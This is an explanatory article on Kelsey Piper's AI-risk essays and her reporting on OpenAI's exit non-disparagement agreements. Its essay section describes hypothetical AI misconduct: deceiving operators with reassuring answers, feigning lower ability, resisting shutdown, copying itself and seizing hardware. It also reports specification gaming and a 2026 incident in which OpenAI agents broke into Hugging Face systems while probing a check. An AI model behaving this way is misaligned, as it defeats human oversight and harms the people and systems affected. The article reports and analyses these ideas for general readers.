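# Kelsey Piper's reporting on AI risk and OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

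## Kelsey Piper's career and her essays explaining AI risk

Kelsey Piper is a journalist in Oakland, California, who writes about artificial intelligence, technology, science and politics. Since 2018 she has written for general readers about the possibility that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, first at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and since August 2025 at The Argument, a liberal opinion magazine. In May 2024 she broke the story of the non-disparagement agreements that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked departing employees to sign. A newcomer can learn most of the subject's vocabulary from her essays explaining AI risk.

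### Career

Vox called Future Perfect its "effective-altruism-inspired" section on its author page for Piper. Members of the effective altruism movement try to use evidence and calculation to work out where money and careers do the most good, and many of them rank AI among the most serious dangers. Piper also covered climate change, vaccine development and factory farming at Vox, and she wrote the section's newsletter. Vox listed her as a senior writer, though The Argument's *The Team* page lists her former job at Vox as staff writer.

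In 2023 she started a blog, Planned Obsolescence, with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. In 2025 Jerusalem Demsas, until then a writer at The Atlantic, founded The Argument. Just before the launch, Tani (2025) reported in *The left gets a new publication* that Demsas had hired Piper as a staff writer. Piper still holds that post.

### The 2018 essay

Vox published Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* on 21 December 2018. The EA Handbook, a set of introductory readings on effective altruism, later included it in its unit on AI.

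Piper arranged the essay as nine questions, beginning with what AI is and whether a computer could ever be as smart as a person. She distinguished narrow AI, which beats people at one defined job such as chess, from general AI, which would surpass them in many fields. Nobody had built general AI in 2018, but researchers had largely stopped writing rules by hand for each problem and were letting systems learn for themselves, and the same methods worked for images, language and games. The price of computing power was also falling about tenfold every decade, and algorithms that had once seemed useless worked when researchers ran them with more computing power.

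Her more startling reason to expect rapid progress was recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. An AI that is worse than people at everything except engineering AI could build a better engineer, which could build a better one again, until the resulting system might be far more capable than humans. I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker and colleague of Alan Turing, described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The process would end in superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at essentially every intellectual task. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom titled his 2014 book on the danger *Superintelligence*.

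Piper makes her central argument under the third question, how AI could wipe people out. Her example is a system designed to estimate some number with high confidence. The goal is not hostile, but more computation increases confidence, so the system would do better by its own measure if it took over the world's hardware, and better still if nobody else needed any. It could free all of that hardware by killing everyone with a biological weapon, and then continue working on its estimate.

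Several things have to be true for the story to work, and much of the essay is a defence of them.

The goal a system learns must differ from the goal its designers had in mind. Piper took real examples of this from a list that the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna had compiled. Researchers who wanted simulated creatures to jump measured how far their feet rose off the ground, and got creatures that grew into tall poles and flipped over. A program playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* found a bug that made a key reappear, and exploited it for points. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Cotra, in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*, later pointed out that even perfect alignment would not make AI good for the world, since the designers' intentions might be bad.

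The next step in Piper's argument, that harmless goals lead to dangerous behaviour, came from *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A chess program gains by capturing a piece. It would also gain by improving its own evaluation of positions, getting more computing power, and stopping anyone who tried to turn it off mid-game. Nobody has to program these behaviours in, because they help with nearly any goal.

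People must also fail to stop the system in time. A capable AI could predict that nervous operators would shut it down, so it would give reassuring answers or appear less able than it was. With internet access, it might copy itself elsewhere or break into other computers. Piper wrote that even if most developers took precautions, everyone's safety would depend on the least cautious one.

The evidence for these premises was uneven in 2018. Experiments supported the claim that AI systems can learn goals different from the intended ones, but the claims that they would seek resources and resist shutdown rested on reasoning about what an ideally goal-driven machine would do. Piper also reported the views of sceptics, including Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, and Yann LeCun of Facebook. She noted that LeCun thought the fears were misplaced but still wanted people working on safety.

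Her remaining questions are about priorities. She cited an estimate that perhaps 50 people in the world worked full time on technical AI safety, and wrote that government policy on general AI hardly existed. She disclosed that she had given money in 2017 and 2018 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the organisations she described. She thought AI could be benevolent if engineers first solve a very hard problem, because a smarter system would understand human values perfectly well without adopting them. Her comparison with climate change is the weakest passage. She wrote that most AI experts think AI carries a much larger risk of human extinction than climate change does, but she supported this with the view of people who study existential risks, a much smaller and more worried group. Elsewhere in the essay she said that experts were far from a consensus. Her modest conclusion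 was that people should be doing the preparatory work, whether or not they should be afraid.

Eight years on, the premise about mismatched goals has held up best. In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out computer tasks autonomously, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that three investigators, including Cotra, reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts for the evaluation group METR. They concluded that the agents had been trying to learn about a check on their work that OpenAI never ran. In 2018 Piper had described a system that hacks a video game's scoring instead of playing the game, and AI that breaks into vulnerable machines over the internet. The incident combined the two behaviors. It is not evidence that AI systems resist being switched off, let alone that they would kill anyone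 for hardware.

Other passages have dated. Piper wrote that nobody knew how to design a system that reads a book and retains the concepts. By April 2026, she was asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to reproduce academic papers, as she mentioned in *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026). Most of her 2018 examples were systems that played games and had a score to maximise. Chatbots, now the typical AI system, learn first from text and then from people's approval, and it is much harder to say what single goal they have, if any. Her description of a system that pushes one objective to its limit therefore does not automatically apply to them.

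### Planned Obsolescence

The blog *Planned Obsolescence* began in the spring of 2023. *Summaries of top forum posts 27th March to 16th April*, a digest of the Effective Altruism Forum, lists it as new. In the announcement, "Kelsey and Ajeya" wrote that much of their thinking was unwritten or in long technical reports, and that they wanted a broader audience for it. Piper seems to have been involved only briefly. The latest posts in Ghost's directory entry for the blog, from October 2023 to November 2024, are by Cotra and Luca Righetti. By April 2026 the blog was on Substack, and Reletter's entry for it listed Cotra as the only author.

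Piper wrote *Is it time for a pause?* (2023) just after an open letter called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. She wanted AI development to slow down at once, because she thought existing models were finally good enough for useful experiments on alignment, so extra time would allow real research. But she cared most about a later pause, when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans obsolete. She thought a halt in 2023 was worth having mainly if it helped people to recognise that point and stop there.

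She was therefore unsure about the letter. She thought outside audits of each new model would be easier to enforce than a halt. A six-month pause might achieve nothing and leave the public thinking it had been a performance. She also worried about competition, because almost no company except OpenAI could have trained a model bigger than GPT-4 in that time. Its rivals would use the pause to catch up, and OpenAI might then make a larger jump than it had planned.

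A reader passed on another objection from Matthew Barnett, who argued that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a ban on large training runs, capability will leap suddenly when the ban ends. He considered gradual progress safer because researchers can test each step. Piper's preference for building slightly bigger models, with a pause for testing after each, partly answers this objection. It does not help if a government drops the ban all at once, for instance in a war, which was one of Barnett's cases.

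The idea of slowing down has since gained support within the industry. In 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favour of pacing AI development. *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, in the newsletter Obsolete, welcomed the letter but called it too weak.

*The costs of caution* is very probably Piper's as well. The blog's audio feed, *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*, credits Cotra and Piper jointly for the whole series, but the post is written in the first person singular and mentions its author's earlier call to move more slowly. It answers a man who had asked on Twitter what a moratorium would mean for people with terminal illnesses. The post argues that about 150,000 people die every day, nearly all from causes that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent. If AI could do the work of top biomedical researchers, the world might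 go from tens of thousands of them to hundreds of millions, and a cure for cancer otherwise expected in 2200 might arrive within years.

The author still wants to go slowly, because the worst outcome would be irreversible. Delay would mean that people die who could have been saved, perhaps an enormous number, but a catastrophe would take away everyone's future along with the cures. One commenter doubted that the benefit of moving faster is so large, because scientists designed the Covid vaccines very quickly and trials and manufacturing took far longer, so more researchers might not have helped much. If that is right, delay does less harm than the author supposes, and the case for caution is easier to make. That case depends far more on how likely the catastrophe is and how much a delay would reduce that likelihood, and the author doesn't estimate either.

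### Explaining AI to people who already use it

In 2018 Piper had to persuade readers that a general-purpose thinking machine was possible. By 2023 many of them were using one, but some people misunderstood what was at stake and asked why anyone would risk the world for trivial toys. *The costs of caution* is partly a reply to them. Piper answered that both the hopes and the fears about AI concern what chatbots are an early step towards.

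By late 2025 she was arguing mostly with people who thought AI was a sham. In *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (2025) she wrote that disliking AI is reasonable but makes people bad at predicting it, because they slide from "I hate this" to "this will not matter". Enthusiasts make a similar mistake when they assume, because they like progress, that AI will smoothly enrich everyone.

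Her most technical piece of this kind is *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column for The Argument that a reader's comment attributes to her. Tyler Austin Harper had argued in The Atlantic that language models do not think but make statistical guesses about which word comes next. Piper replied by explaining how companies train the models.

Developers first create a base model by training it on nearly all the text on the internet to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Piper installed GPT-2, a small, old base model, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". It added an invented clause about a president who resigned under fire, because in ordinary text a phrase like that leads to more description rather than an answer. Developers then use instruction tuning to teach the model to carry out requests. When Piper asked GPT-2 to answer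 in iambic pentameter, it worked the request into a rambling story about a Mrs. Taylor, while Claude wrote a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to reward the answers they prefer, such as accurate ones, and to teach the model to refuse some requests. Piper concluded that predicting text is something a finished chatbot can do but no longer describes what it is.

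A commenter objected that every such model is still a next-token predictor at every stage, and that tuning only shifts the probabilities. The commenter is right that a chatbot produces its answer one token at a time from a set of probabilities, so Piper went too far when she called Harper's statement false. But "misleading" is fair, because those probabilities no longer describe what usually comes next on the internet, and most readers of "it just predicts the next word" will assume that they do.

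Her demonstration also cannot show how much of the difference between GPT-2 and Claude comes from tuning, because GPT-2 is both untuned and, as she admitted, tiny by current standards. She claimed that almost all of the intelligent behaviour comes from the later stages, while the commenter thought that almost all of the information was already in the base model. A fair test would compare a large modern base model with its own tuned version.

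Piper also argued, independently of the training story, that for almost any task on a computer, people will predict Claude's behaviour best by expecting what a very smart and motivated person would do. She had asked Claude to find and install the base model, and it took under five minutes. Meanwhile, in another tab, Claude was modifying a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found her screenshot of the error, read it and fixed the fault. Another reader called her claim hyperbolic and asked whether she would hand Claude a credit card to book a holiday.

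In her reply to Ed Zitron, a columnist who has maintained since 2024 that AI is a financial bubble, Piper compared his early articles with his recent ones. In 2024 he argued that businesses were not really using AI, that it was expensive, and that it had stopped improving. She thought at the time that he might be right. By April 2026, she wrote, GPT-4's level of ability cost about a thousandth of its original price, about 30 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had contracts with a leading AI start-up, and OpenAI was reporting 2 billion dollars of revenue a month. Piper complained that Zitron had kept his conclusion but changed his argument, which now relied on accusing the companies of lying.

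The companies' own revenue figures cannot settle whether they are lying about revenue. But Piper also had evidence from customers and from her own use, and Zitron had admitted he had no proof for one of his main accusations. She conceded, citing an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, that OpenAI made money running GPT-5 but not enough to repay the cost of developing it before the next model replaced it. She also thought coding alone was probably too small a market to justify all the planned data centres unless AI kept improving, and that competition could bankrupt OpenAI, Anthropic or both. She wanted Zitron to make that case. A reader made part of it in a comment, writing that Piper may get more than 100 dollars of value from her 100-dollar subscription, but that this does not show society gets back what it is spending.

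Piper does not accept every optimistic claim about AI. Demsas advertised a public debate between the two of them in May 2026 on whether AI was really changing science, with Piper on the sceptical side.

### Her forecast for 2026

On 29 December 2025 Piper published *AI predictions for 2026*, in which she forecast that the digital world would be transformed while readers' day-to-day lives would be basically the same. She began by asking readers to write down how AI had changed during 2025. She wrote that most people could not name anything, even though the technology had improved massively that year. To show the difference, she gave the same prompts to the best image generators from the start and the end of the year.

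The digital half was right, and early. Anthropic's monthly revenue rose from $700 million in December 2025 to more than $2.3 billion in April, according to figures that Zitron quoted in disbelief. Cotra had made her own forecasts in January, and on 5 March she published an article called "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)", as The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) recounts. The attack on Hugging Face followed in the summer.

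The other half is difficult to score because "basically the same" is so vague. According to Piper, more than half of Americans were using a chatbot at least weekly by April, and the uses she listed included finding out which books a school library lacked and how to sign up for a soccer club. That could count as a change in daily life or as the same life with less searching. Cotra's January forecasts for software, by contrast, were specific enough that she could see within weeks that they were too low.

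### The objection about funding

Some critics distrust the outlets Piper writes for because of who funds them. In *A Losing "Argument"*, published in The Nation, Silverman (2025) reported that The Argument started with 4 million dollars of venture capital at a valuation of 20 million. Its backers included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the former Enron trader John Arnold and Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe. At that valuation, the investors hold about a fifth of the company. Silverman noted that Moskovitz is also a major backer of effective altruism, which Silverman described as convenient for the wealthy, and dismissed Piper's work at Vox as "tech-boosting".

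That label does not fit Piper, who spent those years warning that AI might kill everyone and asking companies to slow down. Silverman also did not point to any article that an investor had shaped. Piper set out her views on AI in 2018, seven years before The Argument had any investors, so their money cannot explain why she holds them. It may help explain why she has a platform, because funders who already worry about AI tend to back magazines that hire people who share the worry. That can affect what readers see even if no one interferes with a story.

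Before Silverman wrote, Demsas had addressed the magazine's independence in response to a question from Tani about the "abundance" movement, which campaigns for more housing and faster building and which several of the magazine's contributors support. Demsas said The Argument would have no "formal relationship" with the movement. That answer did not cover how the magazine handles stories about AI in which its investors have a stake.

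## How OpenAI's exit agreements worked and how Piper exposed them

The two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned in the week of 13 May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, left with a warm message about OpenAI's future. Jan Leike wrote only "I resigned." Six months earlier, Sutskever had joined the board's brief attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive. Outsiders wanted to know whether the departures were a delayed result of that attempt or a protest about safety, but almost none of the former employees who might have known would talk.

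*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published by Vox on Friday 17 May, reported a reason for the silence. Piper had seen the exit agreement, the set of documents that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It included a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Employees who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. The agreement also barred employees from acknowledging that it existed.

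The agreement was probably only part of the reason. Leike had published his own criticism of OpenAI's attitude to safety that same morning. The post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to list everyone who might have signed the agreement. Beth Barnes, who signed it when she left OpenAI and went on to head research at METR, commented on the post that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to keep people quiet, along with AI companies' informal power over researchers who want to work with them. But Barnes had sold all her equity in 2023, so she had less to lose than most.

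Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, had already said publicly that he refused to sign. When simeon_c, a user of the web forum LessWrong, suggested raising money to compensate him, Kokotajlo estimated that he had given up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* later put the equity at about 2 million dollars. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say. Refusing did not free him to reveal what he had learned at work, because he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

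Piper cited Kokotajlo's case in her first article. Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, an analysis of the documents, argued that OpenAI's strategy might still have been working if Kokotajlo had signed. He also wrote that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. That claim is too strong, since at least three other former employees have said they were never under the agreement, either because they did not sign it or because OpenAI never offered it to them.

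### Vested units and tender offers

OpenAI paid its employees partly in profit participation units, a form of equity that its documents called "units". Equity often made up most of what an employee expected to earn. Employees earned the units over time, a process called vesting, on a schedule in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Aestas is a holding company for employees' equity. A quarter of the grant vested after one year, and the rest vested in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. People in the technology industry generally regard vested equity as theirs, much like salary already in their bank account.

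But they could not easily turn it into money. OpenAI was a private company, so nobody could sell units on a stock exchange, and OpenAI treats any transfer made without its written consent as void. In practice, employees sold their units in tender offers, which are organised opportunities for holders of a private company's equity to sell it. OpenAI had held three by June 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). The first was in mid-2021 and the third ended in March 2024. Under the Aestas agreement, the company's manager, another OpenAI entity, set the price and the number of units and decided who could take part.

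A departing employee therefore needed OpenAI's cooperation to keep the units and then needed it again to sell them.

### The release and its clauses

Employees had to sign a general release within 60 days of leaving, or OpenAI would cancel all their units, including the vested ones. Few employees seem to have thought about this condition. In a general release, a person normally gives up legal claims against a company over anything that happened before signing, and many people would sign one without much worry.

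The release that OpenAI (2024) gave departing staff contained such a waiver, with a long list of the claims they were giving up. Under paragraph 14, the employee also agreed not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to any third party about OpenAI, its officers, its investors or its staff, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This promise had no end date, and it covered true criticism as well as false, because the paragraph lists defamatory statements separately.

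In the same paragraph, the employee promised not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers and investors. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* treated this as a ban on anything that might damage the company's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it only stopped people from taking OpenAI's business contacts. Hilton's reading fits the wording better because the promise covers particular relationships and does not mention the company's value.

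In paragraph 10, the employee promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever". The employee could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but was liable if any of those people told anyone else. As a result, people who had signed could not warn colleagues still at the company, and outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because of a contract or because they had nothing to complain about.

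If OpenAI proved a breach, it could claim damages, its legal costs and the return of the units. Employees could still take complaints to government agencies, obey court orders and use any rights the law does not let people sign away, including the right to act together with colleagues over working conditions.

In a separate letter confirming the end of their employment, OpenAI told employees that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units. But under its second-to-last paragraph, the release became void if the employee did not sign within seven days. Missing the seven-day deadline did not itself cancel anyone's units, but it left the employee without a release that OpenAI had approved while the 60 days continued to run.

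In a second article, which Vox published on 22 May, Piper described two cases she had reviewed in which OpenAI enforced the seven-day deadline by email. One employee asked for another week to review the papers, and a company representative answered that the release required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, the representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Yet by signing the release, employees confirmed that OpenAI had advised them to consult a lawyer and that they were not under duress.

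A lawyer who drafts such contracts for companies defended much of OpenAI's conduct to Mowshowitz and argued that people who receive equity should expect a non-disparagement clause. But the lawyer thought the seven-day deadline was far too short and said 21 days would be more usual. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI always extended the deadline when someone held out. An employee who did not know that would have thought they had only a week to find a lawyer, with perhaps millions of dollars at stake.

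### The second letter

One former employee declined to sign and got legal advice. OpenAI then sent him new papers in which it dropped the threat to cancel his units but told him that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". CNBC saw the same sentence in exit documents. It also found that the paperwork required former employees to comply with all applicable company policies "as determined by OpenAI" to take part in a sale, so someone who had signed could still worry about being left out.

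To see what difference the change made, suppose an engineer leaves OpenAI with vested units worth $2 million at the latest tender offer price.

A departing employee who signs keeps her units and can sell them when OpenAI next invites former employees to do so. She must never criticise the company, and if she does, OpenAI can try to take the units back.

If she refuses under the first letter, OpenAI can cancel her units after 60 days, which would cost her 2 million dollars. She is free to criticise the company, subject to the confidentiality terms she accepted when she joined.

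If she refuses under the second letter, her account still shows units worth 2 million dollars, but she cannot sell them in a tender offer or transfer them without OpenAI's consent. She gets money only if OpenAI pays out profits, lists its shares on a stock exchange or changes its mind. In the opening notice of the Aestas agreement, OpenAI warned unit holders that it might never make a profit.

OpenAI could truthfully say in the first and third cases that it had not cancelled her equity. It could say the same about its whole workforce if everyone who received the first letter either signed or got a different letter after objecting. The threat was most useful to the company if it never had to cancel anyone's equity. After the first article appeared, a spokesperson told Piper that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to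 the company told her this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

If the company's statement was correct, Kokotajlo had not lost his units, although he wrote as if he had given them up. But when he refused, OpenAI's own papers gave him reason to think he would lose the money.

It is less clear whether OpenAI ever carried out the tender-offer threat. A spokesperson told Piper that former employees had been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". Mowshowitz pointed out that this did not address what they had signed. In June OpenAI told CNBC that all "eligible" people had received offers at the same price whatever they had signed. Neither Piper nor CNBC reported a case of OpenAI excluding anyone for refusing to sign. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) did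 report that former employees in general had a lower sales limit in at least two tender offers, $2 million compared with $10 million for current staff, and that OpenAI later dropped the difference.

OpenAI could also pressure people in other ways. The Aestas agreement let it buy out a former employee at any time for "Fair Market Value". Former employees told CNBC that whenever they received units, they had to file a tax document listing the units' fair market value as zero, and they asked whether OpenAI could take the units for nothing. The company said it had never forced a repurchase at that price.

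Piper overstated one of these powers when she wrote that OpenAI could reduce any dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. The clause applies only when the company removes someone as a member of Aestas on certain grounds. But one of those grounds is that the person's continued membership would, in the company's good-faith judgement, be "materially adverse" to its interests, so an employee planning to criticise OpenAI would still have had reason to worry.

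### What the executives had signed

Altman responded to Piper's first article on Saturday 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, but that a provision about possible equity cancellation should never have been in its exit documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." In a message leaked to Piper, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

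The 2019 date is plausible because someone who left OpenAI in 2017, when it was only a non-profit and had no equity to give, recalled signing a non-disparagement agreement without any threat to equity.

By then Piper had obtained hundreds of pages of documents. One was the Aestas agreement, which OpenAI had cited as the source of its authority when one employee challenged it. She scrolled to the last page to see who had set up the system. All three signatures were Altman's, one for the company's manager and two on behalf of its members, for whom the manager held a power of attorney. Piper messaged her editor on a Sunday night to ask for a call. Vox published the key documents with her second article, so readers could compare the signatures with the apologies.

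| Document | Signed by | What OpenAI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Letter confirming the end of employment | Jason Kwon, then general counsel, and Diane Yoon, vice-president of people | Take vested units unless the employee signed a release within 60 days |
| General release | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Enforce lifelong silence in return for units the employee had already earned |
| Aestas agreement, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman | Cancel units without a release, and choose who could sell |

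The case against Kwon is the strongest. The letter is short, its sentence about losing units is plain, and Kwon was the company's top lawyer. It is hard to believe that someone in his position didn't understand the letter until spring 2024. Lightcap's signature is nearly as damaging, because keeping vested units is the first substantive term in the release.

By signing the Aestas agreement, Altman approved terms that let OpenAI cancel the vested units of people who did not sign a release. His signature does not prove that he read the clause, which comes around page 51 of a dense legal document, or that he remembered it a year later. The agreement also does not contain the non-disparagement clause. Someone who read all of it would have learned that departing employees must give up their legal claims, but might not have known that OpenAI was using this requirement to stop them from criticising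 the company.

If the "this" in Altman's denial meant the existence of any power to cancel vested equity, he had signed a document that contained one. If it meant the way staff were using that power, his signature is little evidence that he knew. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that the documents suggested Altman did know. Piper wrote, more cautiously, that it was hard to understand how the executives could have signed such papers without realising what was going on. Mowshowitz thought the clause was too unusual for lawyers to have added without consulting the people in charge. That is a reasonable suspicion, but it is not evidence that anyone discussed the clause with Altman.

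When Piper asked how the clauses could have got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused. OpenAI did not respond when she asked whether Altman's statement contradicted his signature.

Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI claimed to have noticed the problem in February and begun updating its papers in April, earlier than Kwon said. Piper had exit papers with the same kind of terms from as late as 29 April. On either account, OpenAI seems to have kept using the terms after someone there had recognised that they were wrong.

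### Whether the agreements were enforceable

Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law. One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". An unusual contract can still be binding, depending on its terms.

OpenAI's legal position was weakest on what it gave employees in return for signing. A promise is generally enforceable as a contract only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Letting people keep what they already own does not count. The release listed only one benefit for the employee, who would keep "all equity Units, if any, vested" by the leaving date. If those units already belonged to the employee, OpenAI was giving nothing in return for lifelong silence. Employees with no vested units received nothing either way.

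OpenAI's best reply would be that the employee did not yet own the units outright. OpenAI had the right to cancel them until the employee met a condition, and giving up that right would be worth something. But the condition in the Aestas agreement was a release of claims about matters up to the employee's departure, and a promise about future speech does not release any claim. An employee could have sent OpenAI an ordinary release within the 60 days and argued that this met the condition.

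The company could then point out that the same section requires the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". But if OpenAI could add any terms it liked, employees never securely owned their vested units, because the company could always demand something nobody would agree to. Courts usually expect a party with this kind of discretion to use it in good faith. The section also lists rights that the release could not take away, such as claims over what the company did after the person left. Those limits suggest that the drafters had lawsuits in mind. The employee seems to have the better argument, though a judge or arbitrator could have disagreed.

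The tender-offer threat might have been harder to fight. Nobody was entitled to take part in a tender offer, so a promise to let someone sell would be a new benefit and could count as payment, though OpenAI would have had to write that promise into the release. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally have a lot of discretion over how they repurchase equity, and that many are aggressive about it.

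Some employees also had an argument against the agreements under labour law. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to act together, ruled against severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The ruling does not cover supervisors. OpenAI's release had an exception for rights under labour law, but an employee would have needed to know that law quite well to work out which criticisms the exception allowed.

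Barnes wrote that, according to more recent legal advice, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, especially on a strict reading of the non-disparagement clause. When she signed, she had assumed that the clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Others were understandably more cautious. Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco, where each side paid half the costs and the loser normally paid the winner's legal fees. Even a former employee with a good case would have risked a large part of their savings. Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI began releasing most former staff from the clause within a week of Piper's first article. Apparently, no court had ruled on the clause by then.

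## What changed after the reports

OpenAI backed down in stages. In his apology of 18 May 2024, Altman promised that the company would not cancel vested equity and invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him. On 22 May, the day Vox published Piper's second article, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). By that evening OpenAI had sent Piper a longer statement, which Vox added to the article.

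OpenAI said in the statement that it would never take away vested equity, even from people who had refused to sign, and that it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also said it would release former employees from the clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The next day it repeated the promise about equity in a message to former employees, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. The statement did not mention the ordinary confidentiality terms that employees accept when they join.

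Piper deserves most of the credit for this. OpenAI might have rewritten its exit papers anyway, since Kwon's team had already noticed the problem, but nothing suggests it had planned to release people who had already signed.

### Who was still bound

In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the departing employee. OpenAI's standard release bound only the employee, so the exception for mutual clauses did not affect most former staff. People usually get a mutual clause by negotiating for one, and those with the power to negotiate tend to be senior and are likely to know the most about how the company made its decisions. OpenAI could therefore release nearly everyone from non-disparagement and still silence the few people whose accounts would matter most.

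The exception is defensible, since someone who had bargained for OpenAI's silence might not want to lose it. But OpenAI could have offered those people a choice.

OpenAI later described its policy inconsistently. Kwon kept the exception in a letter to five senators on 31 July, according to a syndicated report carried by NDTV. Almost immediately afterwards, a spokesperson told The Washington Post (2024) that OpenAI had voided the provisions "for all current and former employees". Altman also left out the exception in a post on 1 August. Kwon's version is probably accurate, because it was a formal reply to the senators and matches the May statement.

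It was also unclear whether OpenAI had notified everyone. Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees and did not say who the others were. A few people publicly confirmed receiving the message. Silence from the rest proved little, because anyone still bound might not have been free to say so. Kwon told the senators that OpenAI had informed employees in May and followed up in July. That did not satisfy Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024), who asked Altman in their own letter for copies of both messages and details of any other steps OpenAI had taken to tell people.

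Someone who missed the message could still point to OpenAI's public announcement, and a court would probably have little sympathy for OpenAI if it sued them for relying on it. The announcement would be less reassuring to anyone unsure whether their own clause counted as mutual.

### The promise about tender offers

Piper called the statement "a huge step forward" but wanted OpenAI to also promise not to bar anyone from selling equity because they had refused to sign something or had criticised the company.

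In June OpenAI mostly equalized how it treated current and former employees in equity sales. It gave both groups the same sales limit, and CNBC reported that it would also stop excluding former employees who worked for competitors and would not force anyone to sell units back at "fair market value". Current staff would still come first if people wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. Piper's reporting was only one cause of the change, since CNBC had also reported on the sales earlier that month and shareholders were complaining.

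The line about competitors is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance to Piper in May that former employees could sell their equity wherever they worked. Both statements can be true only if people at rival companies had been selling through some separate arrangement.

A policy of equal treatment is weaker than the promise Piper asked for, because OpenAI could change the policy and had not mentioned critics. In a letter dated 22 July, Brian Schatz and four colleagues (U.S. Senate, 2024) asked OpenAI to give up any power to penalise people who raised concerns, including by excluding them from tender offers. In his reply, Kwon repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity but did not address tender offers. OpenAI seems never to have made the promise explicitly, but its rules did loosen in practice. Fortune (2024) raised the possibility that even the leaders of Anthropic, a direct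 competitor, could sell any OpenAI shares they held in the late 2024 tender offer.

### The open letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, including four current employees who signed anonymously. The group argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

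The signatories asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording would cover tender offers and makes no exception for mutual clauses. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and a culture in which employees could speak openly as long as they protected trade secrets. Their most demanding request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

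Piper's articles came before the letter but were probably not the main reason for it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed, traced the four principles to OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements and its firing of his colleague Leopold Aschenbrenner, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). People like Saunders and Kokotajlo already knew what OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Her reporting may have made it safer for some of them to use their names, since OpenAI had begun releasing former employees from non-disparagement agreements less than two weeks before the letter.

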